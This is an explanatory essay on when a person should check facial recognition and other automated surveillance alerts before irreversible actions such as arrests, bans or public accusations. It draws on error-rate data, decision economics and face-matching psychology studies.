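# Human review before irreversible actions in automated surveillance, and the law on private people who monitor one another

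## From a recording to an action against a person

In automated surveillance, software rather than a person picks out the people or events that deserve attention. A security camera that nobody watches only stores pictures. When it is connected to software that compares faces with a list of known people, it produces an alert whenever somebody on the list may be present. A police officer who receives the alert may arrest the person, or a shop may throw him out. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that the harm remains, wholly or largely, after everyone has admitted the mistake and corrected the record. Private people now use much of the same technology, from doorbell cameras to face search websites, and they act on the results too.

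Suppose a man puts two bottles of whisky in his bag and leaves a shop without paying, and a camera above the aisle records him. The process that leads from recording him to acting against him, or against someone who looks like him, has five stages: capture, matching, alert, review and action.

### Capture

The shop owns the camera, and its staff usually find the footage and decide which face belongs to the thief. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that officers investigating a crime might also collect footage from phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media, as well as CCTV.

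A poor picture is the obvious problem at this stage, since a ceiling camera may catch little more than the top of a cap. A less obvious problem is a clear picture of an innocent person. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes the case of Byron Long, aged 66, who walked into a B&M discount store in Cardiff in April 2025 and learned that the shop had barred him for stealing £75 of goods three weeks earlier. On that earlier visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and CCTV confirmed that he paid. Facewatch, which supplies face matching to British shops, blamed human error and said its technology had not failed. That may well be true. The fault seems to have been in the record of the earlier visit, in which case the software could have recognised Long correctly and still led staff to accuse him of a theft he didn't commit.

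### Matching

The software finds the face in the picture and turns its features into a string of numbers, called a template. It compares this template with the templates on file and gives each pair a similarity score. A police search produces a list of candidates, ranked from most to least similar.

The system sorts pictures by resemblance and never establishes who the man is. In any collection, one picture has to be the most similar. For this reason, *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, states the rule that a search alone does not give police a positive identification.

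How much this matters depends on whether the thief is in the database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reports a test of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, Britain's shared library of custody photographs. In 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among roughly 180,000 reference images, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times. If the whisky thief has never been arrested, the same search, run with no minimum score, still returns a list of candidates, all of them the wrong person. The ranking looks the same in both cases, so the operator has only the scores as a clue to whether the thief is in the database.

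People influence the result at this stage too. In Cheshire, where police use face matching mainly for thefts and similar crimes, officers choose which stills to submit, crop them and sometimes enhance them. According to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025), the force found that a tight crop, with only a couple of millimetres of background, usually works best, although a wider one sometimes works. Whether a theft produces a match can therefore depend on how an officer crops the still.

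### Alert

The system's user can filter out weak resemblances by setting a threshold, a minimum score below which the software discards a candidate. The National Physical Laboratory tested different thresholds on the 3,513 searches for people in the database and another 3,914 for people who were not in it.

| Threshold | Person is in the database: searches in every 1,000 that find them | Person is not in the database: searches in every 1,000 that return someone else |
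|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold finds more people but produces more false alerts, meaning alerts that point to the wrong person, and this tradeoff worsens quickly. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more people per 1,000 searches for someone who is there and produces 27 false alerts per 1,000 searches for someone who is not. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 finds only 8 more people and produces another 299 false alerts.

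Error rates also vary by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, searches using photographs of Black women returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Such an error harms the lookalike in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph.

The test subjects behind these figures were actors, extras and police cadets, and their photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Results will be worse with footage from a shop ceiling, but the test can't be used to estimate how much worse. Scores also can't be compared directly between products. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes in a 2026 briefing that some police systems for scanning crowds use a threshold of 0.6. That setting would be reckless for the Cognitec software, but those systems may use a different algorithm and scale.

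No setting is correct in itself. The Home Office guide leaves the police to decide how many wanted people they are willing to miss in order to spare others a false alert.

### Live and retrospective searches

After the whisky theft, police can take a still from the footage and search for the man in a database, which is called retrospective face recognition. The shop can also put his face on a watchlist and use live face recognition, in which a camera at the entrance compares people with the watchlist as they pass, to pick him out if he comes back.

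Police routinely use retrospective searching. The Home Office's companion factsheet, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), reports over 25,000 searches a month on the national database. A mistaken match identifies someone whose photograph is already on file and who may have been nowhere near the shop, but officers have time to check where that person was.

With live facial recognition, an officer has only moments to decide what to do as the person walks past. An earlier laboratory test of the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police use, described in the Home Office guide, found an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by was at worst 1 in 6,000. False alerts have been rarer on the street. POST reports that the force received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, and gives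 the false positive rate as 0.0003%. That rate is the chance that a person walking past the camera is wrongly flagged, whereas the chance that any given alert is wrong is about 1 in 200.

One such error led the Metropolitan Police to stop and question Shaun Thompson, a youth worker. He took the force to court and lost, but Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that the judges decided only the legal points he raised.

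In a hybrid approach, officers in South Wales and Gwent can photograph someone they have stopped and run the search from a phone. In one example from the Home Office guide, police used the app to identify a suspected shoplifter who had given false details, then arrested the suspect.

### Review and action

Human review means that a person checks the alert before anyone acts on it, and has the information, time and authority to reject it. In a retrospective police search, a trained operator first compares the candidates with the still from the shop. If the operator accepts one, an investigating officer looks again and considers the rest of the evidence. In Cheshire, two members of staff also examine each match separately and then discuss it.

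NIST (2019), the US standards institute, found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first in the list but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

Most searches end here without identifying anyone. Cheshire's team reviewed 873 cases between June and August 2024 and identified 126 suspects, about one in seven. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%, in a review that also covered searches for child abuse investigations. Neither figure measures how many of the accepted matches were wrong. The College of Policing lists the Cheshire practice as "untested", and a rising number of identified suspects is a poor measure of a safeguard meant to rule suspects out.

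The action against the whisky thief might then be a visit from an officer, an arrest, or a ban from the shop. The best protection at this point is corroboration, meaning evidence that does not come from the alert, such as a witness, a bank card, or the stolen bottles. Even an accurate alert does not settle what action to take. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests, so in more than half of the cases the system found the right person but no arrest followed.

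### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three stock phrases to describe the reviewer's position. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes checkpoints at which people validate or override a system's decisions before they take effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

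The shop could connect its face matching to an automatic door. With a human in the loop, the door stays open until a guard has checked the alert and pressed a button. With a human on the loop, the door locks at once and the guard can release it. If there is no guard, the loop has no human. The software and its error rate are the same in all three cases. But when the guard is busy elsewhere, the first arrangement may let a thief in, while the second may keep an innocent customer out.

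A person can approve an automated system's actions without reviewing them. For example, a guard who presses the button for every alert approves each lockout without checking it. The Home Office maintains in its factsheet that police face recognition is not automated decision making, because officers and trained operators always make the decisions. That is a fair account of the procedure, but evidence is needed to show whether those decisions amount to a real check.

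### Three watchers

So far, the state has done most of the watching. Police have trained operators and written procedures, courts can examine what they did, and the rules are expanding. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

A company can also review its alerts, though with less support. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, planned to extend Facewatch facial recognition from just over 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). In its shop at Elephant and Castle in London, three members of staff approached a customer, Warren Rajah. One looked back and forth between her phone and his face, then nodded, and they ordered him to leave. The alert concerned somebody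 else. Sainsbury's said this was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use", and on its account the alert was right and the review failed. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to prove he was not on its list, and the shop offered him a £75 voucher.

Companies are also working more closely with the state. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan to notify police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a shop. Staff would have very little time to check the face match before police are alerted.

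Suppose another customer filmed the whisky theft on her phone. She uploads a still to a face search website, picks the most similar result and posts the name in a neighbourhood group. She has captured, matched, reviewed and acted by herself within a few minutes. If the thief has no photographs online, the site may return a lookalike, as the police software does when the suspect is missing from the database. But no trained operator looks at the result, and nobody is responsible for correcting her. By the time she deletes the post, other people may have copied it. If she had given the recording to the police instead, it would have entered their process at the capture stage, before the review.

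Scholars call this kind of watching lateral surveillance. The media scholar Andrejevic introduced the term in *The Work of Watching One Another*, where he argued that people were adopting the methods of marketers and law enforcement to investigate their friends, relatives and possible partners. His definition, quoted in Hacking with Care's *On Lateral Surveillance (when hell is other people)* (2015), covers surveillance tools used by "individuals, rather than by agents of institutions public or private". Private monitoring, as discussed here, is broader than his main examples, since a doorbell camera or a pair of smart glasses mostly records strangers. Andrejevic thought watching among equals imitated and amplified watching from above, and he did not expect it to take its place. A phone recording that ends up in a police search fits that description.

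The police and the supermarket have a review stage, but it is hard to make it work. There is usually no such stage for the woman with the phone, and it is far from clear who could impose one. The remaining questions are when a person must check an alert before anyone takes an irreversible action, and what law should bind private people who watch one another.

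## When an action cannot be undone and a check is worth the delay

The same kind of alert may lead a shop to ban a customer or police to arrest a man, and it would be odd to demand the same check before each. A shop that bans the wrong customer can lift the ban the same afternoon. Police who arrest the wrong man can release him, but they can't undo the night he spent in a cell or make his employer forget why he missed work.

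### Degrees of irreversibility

Actions can be more or less reversible, depending on how much harm remains after correction, how long the correction takes, and whether information has leaked in the meantime.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents a scale for AI agents that change files, databases and public information, and much of it also applies to surveillance. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A bank that freezes an account can usually meet the first two. A government that deports someone may fail the second because it needs another country's cooperation to bring the person back. A published accusation fails the third once a stranger reads it.

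The scale has a separate class for actions that leave a limited difference behind, provided the person in charge of the agent accepts that difference. This works when that person owns the file. In surveillance, the police or the shop would be accepting a remaining harm to someone else.

| Action on a false alert | What the authority can restore | Time to correct it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
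| Flag in a file | The earlier entry | Minutes, once someone notices | Little, unless other offices have copied the flag |
| Frozen account | Access to the money | Days or weeks | Missed rent, late fees, a wary bank |
| Street stop | Nothing, but it ends quickly | Minutes | Lost time, embarrassment, whatever onlookers concluded |
| Arrest | Liberty and perhaps a clean record | Hours to months | Time in a cell, possibly a lost job |
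| Published accusation | The original post or article | Never complete | Copies, and readers who miss the correction |
| Deportation | Permission to return | Months or years, if at all | Separation from family, danger abroad |
| Lethal strike | Nothing | Never | A death |

The order in the middle is debatable. Most people would rather answer an officer's questions for two minutes than lose access to their money for a month, even though a bank can reverse a freeze and refund the fees, and nobody can undo a street stop. Irreversibility differs from severity, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against using one as a substitute for the other. The need for a check depends on the lasting harm, which depends on both.

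Mistakes also get harder to correct as other people build on them. In one of the pair's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the changes another writer had made since. Similarly, if a second agency copies a wrong police flag and a third refuses somebody a licence because of it, deleting the original entry solves very little.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for AI agents in finance, draws the line in a similar place. It grades a case note as reversible, but treats filing a suspicious-activity report as irreversible, with legal effect. Both documents may contain the same suspicion about the same customer, but filing the report sends that suspicion outside the bank.

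Grading actions in this way takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 150 software tools from the pair's own register, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a class. Only 75 matched the register, and Sufi rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the register did. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the result, which is often also the hardest thing to establish about a false accusation.

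Small harms can also add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, scores each action from 0 for a read-only database query to 1 for authorising a weapons release, and keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit set by a commander, the agent must pause and ask permission to continue. A police force could keep a similar count of mistaken stops. But any such total makes some number of stops equivalent to a death, and it's hard to see how anyone would choose that number.

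### Why waiting has a value of its own

Economists worked out in the 1970s why someone should hesitate before an irreversible step, even if the step looks worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Once the government builds the road, it can't get the old forests back, however valuable they turn out to have been. Waiting a year keeps both choices open, which is worth something if the government will know more by then.

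The same reasoning applies to an arrest. Suppose an alert is right four times in five, a correct arrest brings a benefit of 10, and a mistaken one does lasting harm of 30, in arbitrary units. Arresting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a simple comparison of averages favours it over doing nothing.

Now suppose the suspect's travel card would show conclusively whether he was across town at the time of the theft. If officers check it first, they will arrest him only if he is guilty, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is a gain of 6, so they should check first unless the delay would lower the average by more than that.

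Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, E[max] − max E, which is the average result of choosing after learning the facts minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. In the arrest example, it is 8 − 2 = 6. It can never be negative, because a person who learns more can still make the same choice. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that even risk-neutral decision makers take irreversible steps too often when they replace uncertain values with averages.

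Fisher stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision maker learns something by waiting, and Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the option value can't exceed the value of the information. The guard who presses the button for every alert therefore adds delay but no option value. A reviewer who looks again at the same blurred still may add a little, but one who asks to see the till receipt can add much more, because the receipt doesn't depend on the face match.

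Sometimes a person can learn the facts only by acting. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier analysed decisions in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and found that there can then be no reason to wait. An officer who can't tell from a screen whether a passer-by is the wanted man may have to stop him and ask his name. The stop is then part of the check, although it also does him a small harm.

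Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the corresponding rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. Applying this rule to an alert first requires knowing how likely the alert is to be right.

### How many alerts are right

A system's error rate doesn't settle this by itself. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of all the people scanned who really are what the system is looking for. Let p be the base rate, s the detection rate (the share of listed people the system picks out) and f the false alert rate (the share of everyone else it flags by mistake). Then:

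share of alerts that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The fraction is the number of correct alerts divided by the total number of alerts. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people on the watchlist. It detects 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. That produces 9 correct alerts and about 10 wrong ones, so only about 47% of alerts are correct, even though the system makes mistakes about very few of the people it scans.

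A reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong alerts and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones would leave about 8.6 right alerts and 2 wrong ones, raising the share that are right to about 81%. These reviewer figures are assumptions, and measured performance varies. In the next table, they stay fixed and only the number of listed people in the crowd changes.

| Listed people among 100,000 | Alerts that are right before review | Alerts that are right after review |
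|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 30% |
| 10 | 47% | 81% |
| 100 | 90% | 98% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, and their approval multiplies the odds that an alert is right by 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.20). Where almost nobody on the list is present, most of the alerts that pass review are still wrong.

Police systems on the street now have false alert rates far below 1 in 10,000. The Metropolitan Police rate that POST gives works out at about 1 in 300,000, which would raise the share in the worked example from 47% to about 97% without any review. But the base rate still matters. At fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past and the system raised one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. At busy London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces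 and also had one false alert, so the two trials look much alike by false alert rate, the measure police usually publish. But Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the station trial produced no correct alerts.

Results also vary widely within one force. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists two summer deployments with watchlists of about 18,000 people each. On Deptford High Street, the cameras produced 7 true alerts from an estimated 2,871 faces, or one in 410. At Leicester Square, they produced one true alert from 28,189 faces. The record also has a column for "unconfirmed" true alerts, which don't count towards the false alert rate, so the published false alert rates may be somewhat too low.

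In Australia, as in London, the error rate is far lower per face scanned than per alert. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported nine false alerts, an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated that rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) notes that the system raised 292 alerts in all, so 3.08% of them were wrong.

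### A test for when a review pays

Suppose that without a check, somebody would act on every alert at once. Let q be the share of alerts that are right, B the benefit of acting on a right one and H the lasting harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting at once is then worth, on average:

qB − (1 − q)H

A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong alerts but also dismisses a share m of the right ones. The check costs c, and the delay causes an expected loss of D. Reviewing first is worth:

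q(1 − m)B − (1 − q)(1 − d)H − c − D

The review pays if this second amount is larger than the amount for acting at once, which simplifies to:

(1 − q)dH > c + D + qmB

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the expense of the reviewer's work plus the harm from delay and from rejecting correct alerts.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should check a reading if its probability of being correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where L is the loss from an error and r is the error rate that remains after review. The two rules agree if delay does no harm and losing a correct alert is as bad as acting on a wrong one. Neither assumption suits an arrest, but the paper's main conclusion still applies, which is that no single confidence threshold is right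 for decisions with different consequences.

The table below applies the test to a theft suspect and a reported gunman. The numbers are invented, and in each case d is 0.8, m is 0.05 and c is 1. For the gunman, a 30-second delay in responding to a real attack adds 200 units of harm, and a ten-minute delay adds 4,000. D is that added harm multiplied by the chance that the alert is right.

| | Theft suspect | Gun alert, 30-second look | Gun alert, 10-minute check | Gun alert and a caller reporting shots, 30-second look |
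|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right, q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lasting harm, H | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Benefit, B | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss from delay, D | 1 | 20 | 400 | 180 |
| Harm the review prevents | 8 | 360 | 360 | 40 |
| Total cost of the review | 2.45 | 46 | 426 | 406 |
| Better choice | Check first | Check first | Act at once | Act at once |

The theft case is easy because the loss does not grow while an officer checks for a whisky receipt, and police who already have a name can make the arrest next week. With these numbers, arresting every suspect at once would do slightly more harm than good, even though nine in ten alerts are right.

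The gun alert is harder because both kinds of mistake can be terrible. If armed officers rush at somebody holding an umbrella, they may shoot him. A 30-second look at the picture is worth the delay, but a ten-minute investigation is not. On these numbers, the 30-second look would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught only a fifth of the false alerts. Once a caller independently reports shots, the alert is so likely to be right that even that short look is not worth the delay.

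It is easy to underestimate c, because reviewers' time is limited and checking one case delays all the others in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes that delay. A force that can't check everything should review the cases with the largest expected saving, which *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves is the best use of a fixed number of reviews.

Human review can be most useful when the machine is fairly confident. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that a review is worth most at a score of one half only if both kinds of error do equal harm. If a wrong arrest does ten times as much harm (H) as a right one does good (B), a perfect reviewer is most useful when the alert has about a 91% chance of being right, which is H / (H + B). A rule that sends a person only the alerts the machine is least certain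 about would skip many of those that most need checking.

Passing the test doesn't justify the action. The test only compares review with acting at once, and dropping the alert may be better than either. For a lethal strike, H is so large that the mistakes a good reviewer misses may outweigh any benefit. In that case, review is better than striking at once, but the strike is still wrong without much stronger evidence.

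The test also applies to the woman who filmed the whisky theft on her phone. She should nearly always check the man's identity before naming him online, because she loses almost nothing by waiting a day, and someone wrongly named could be linked to the theft for years.

### When the delay does lasting harm

Waiting can also be irreversible. A missing child may leave a station with the man who took her, or an armed attacker may open fire, while someone is still checking the screen. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the same theory in environmental policy, identifies this problem in climate change, where governments may be unable to recover what they spend on prevention or to reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better science. The decision rule can account for both risks, but it then doesn't always favour waiting.

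In the test, this loss belongs in D, and it doesn't always grow steadily. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes delays that gradually reduce the benefit of acting from those that eliminate the chance to act. A four-minute check does very little harm if the child's train leaves in five minutes, but may end the chance to help if it leaves in three. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets criteria for automating software defence, compares the time available with the time a competent person needs. If the time available is shorter, a person cannot approve each action, so the designers must either let the system act without approval or not automate the action.

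Part of the answer is a provisional measure, a limited and easily reversed step taken while a person checks the alert. The simplest versions of the option value argument assume a choice between acting fully and waiting, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when there are choices in between. Station staff could hold the train for a few minutes, or an officer could sit next to the girl and talk to her. Police can wait to arrest the man beside her until somebody has established who he is.

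A provisional measure is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss from delay by more than the expected harm it does to innocent people. Suppose that locking the inner doors after the gun alert reduces the expected loss during a ten-minute check from 400 units to 100, but does 20 units of harm when the alert is false. Since nine alerts in ten are false, that harm averages 18 units per alert. The total expected loss from the review falls from 426 units to 144, which is less than the 360 units of harm the review prevents, so the ten-minute check is worthwhile again.

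*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a similar choice in computer security, using 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When software immediately isolated whatever it classified as malicious with high confidence, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defenders contained only 17 attacks, partly because the software dismissed some real ones. The software also took 16 actions a day, two of them against innocent targets. An administrator can reconnect an isolated account, so that error rate may be acceptable for the sake of speed, but it would be scandalous for arrests.

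In live face recognition, the check is often a brief stop. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the Metropolitan Police system wrongly flagged ten people in a year; officers spoke briefly to six of them and didn't stop the other four. In Western Australia, all nine false alerts led to an interaction with police and none to an arrest. These outcomes are much better than wrongful arrests, but the burden may not fall evenly. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in London involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases can't show whether the burden is uneven, but they are a good reason to keep counting stops as well as arrests.

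Provisional measures do little against a man who is already shooting, and they can gradually stop being provisional. A bank may freeze an account for an hour while someone calls the customer. If nobody calls, the freeze can last until the customer's rent is overdue, and lifting it will no longer undo the harm.

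## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The watchlist example assumed that the reviewer rejected 80% of the wrong alerts and passed 95% of the right ones, and its results depend heavily on those percentages. Psychologists have measured how well people perform the central task in reviewing a face match, which is deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

### Matching the faces of strangers

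Most people recognise their friends even in bad photographs, but even passport officers make mistakes when matching strangers to photographs. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Each student in the test brought a numbered card to an officer's desk. The officer typed in the number, and for ten seconds a laptop showed either the student's photograph or that of a similar-looking student. Officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

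In some ways this was an easy test. The photographs were only days old, and the experimenters had to find each lookalike among 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

The officers in the study had done the job for more than eight years on average, but the long-serving ones were no more accurate than recent recruits. In a second test, with older photographs, 27 officers did about as well as 38 students but took much longer. On a standard face matching test, the officers scored 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population. Nearly all of them had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suspect that officers don't learn from practice because they rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing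 would give 50%.

Someone reviewing a police search has a harder job than an officer at a counter, because the software supplies a list of similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built such lists from Australian passport photographs. Cognitec software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the experimenters replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the person searched for. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the person wasn't in the list.

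| Group | Number of people | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport officers. The photographs were often many years apart, and two thirds of the lists concerned children or young people, whose faces change quickly. But ageing can't explain why the officers also did badly when the person wasn't on the list. White and colleagues attribute the errors to the size of the database. Because the software can search a million faces, it finds strangers who look alike, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

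The specialists did better because they picked the wrong face less often; they overlooked the right person as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong matches helps a reviewer prevent wrongful arrests, but the experiment can't establish that training produced this skill. The seven examiners had received more training than the other officers, but they also worked alongside other specialists and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it.

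### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

Nobody told the participants in these tests the answer, but a police operator usually knows that the software has flagged a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. In some booklets, each pair had a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same" in half of these booklets and "different" in the other half. The results below exclude 33 volunteers who got the control questions about celebrities wrong.

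| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which treats a reviewer rather like face matching software. Each pair gives the reviewer some impression of similarity, and the reviewer answers "same" if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer's impressions separate real matches from false ones, and the criterion is the reviewer's threshold. If z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve, then:

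sensitivity = z(correct matches) − z(false matches)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct matches) + z(false matches)]

Volunteers who read the label "same person" could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. If labels distracted people from the faces, as an earlier explanation held, the volunteers should have become worse at telling faces apart. So telling reviewers to look harder may not fix the problem.

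This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence, but it may not require a machine. Labels had the same effect whether volunteers were told they came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by people than those made by computers. A second officer who knows the first officer's decision may therefore be biased toward the same decision.

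The shift was modest, and the labels were wrong half the time, far more often than a modern system would be. People may miss more of a system's mistakes when it has a better record. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that labels swayed even people told to ignore them. After a round in which every label was correct, participants trusted the labels more and made more mistakes when wrong ones appeared. The labels' influence also grows as the comparison gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when masks covered part of the face.

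### When mistakes are rare

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs show different people, but at a border hardly anyone presents someone else's passport. People tend to overlook things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises Papesh and Goldinger's test of this effect with faces. Participants missed 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

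Only about 1 in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition alerts is wrong, so an operator could approve alerts for weeks without seeing a wrong one. As the software improves, its remaining mistakes become rarer and a reviewer is more likely to let each one through. In retrospective searches, reviewers may instead start to overlook correct matches, because most of these searches identify nobody and reviewers rarely see the right person in a list.

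Mueller and colleagues then ran their own test with 110 Londoners and 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were false matches. Participants judged each pair alone, then again with a real face recognition system's answer. They knew the system was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. It made no mistakes on these faces. The advice improved participants' scores, but nobody got everything right, because people kept overruling correct answers.

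One group saw only the system's verdict and the other saw its similarity score. Both groups were equally good at telling faces apart, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "same" within the first 40 pairs. They were also overconfident about the pairs the system had rated as close.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on the prevalence effect. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 78 people judge three sets of 40 face pairs with machine advice. False matches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a set, and accuracy did not differ reliably between them. But the 10% and 5% sets contained only four and two false matches, so a couple of unusually easy or hard faces could decide the result. Participants did lean towards "same" in those sets, as the older work would predict. Some of the difference in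 results may arise because Papesh and Goldinger told people after each answer whether they had been right, while Kokje and colleagues did not. The shift towards "same" when false matches are rare now looks well established, but it is less certain how many extra mistakes it causes.

### Time pressure, scores and other information

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered on their own, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but remained well below the system's.

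Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one 1,513 times. They also gave up a correct answer to follow the system in 138 of the 774 judgments on pairs it got wrong. They did so in 33% of such judgments when they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% when they had felt certain.

People relied on the system more when they had less time. Hua and colleagues expected them to accept more of its errors too, but found no statistically reliable increase. With only two machine errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed an increase. More time also helped only slightly. With the system's advice, people scored 79.8% when they saw the faces for ten seconds and 77.6% when they saw them for two.

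If the only aim is to judge the most pairs correctly, these results support leaving the decision to the machine alone. But overall accuracy treats a missed match and a false match as equally bad, which they are not when the result is an arrest. The participants also had only two faces to compare, whereas an investigator can find out where the suspect was.

Designers often hope that explaining a system's verdicts will help people catch more errors. Kokje and colleagues tested a simple explanation with 75 participants, adding a similarity percentage to the verdict "match" or "mismatch". Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the percentage didn't help at all when the verdict was wrong. This isn't very surprising, since the percentage came from the same faulty comparison. A fuller explanation might do better, but it would need to include information that the verdict doesn't.

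In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that the system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, though it was the same system each time. The stated accuracy made no reliable difference. Wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice, which agrees with the older studies.

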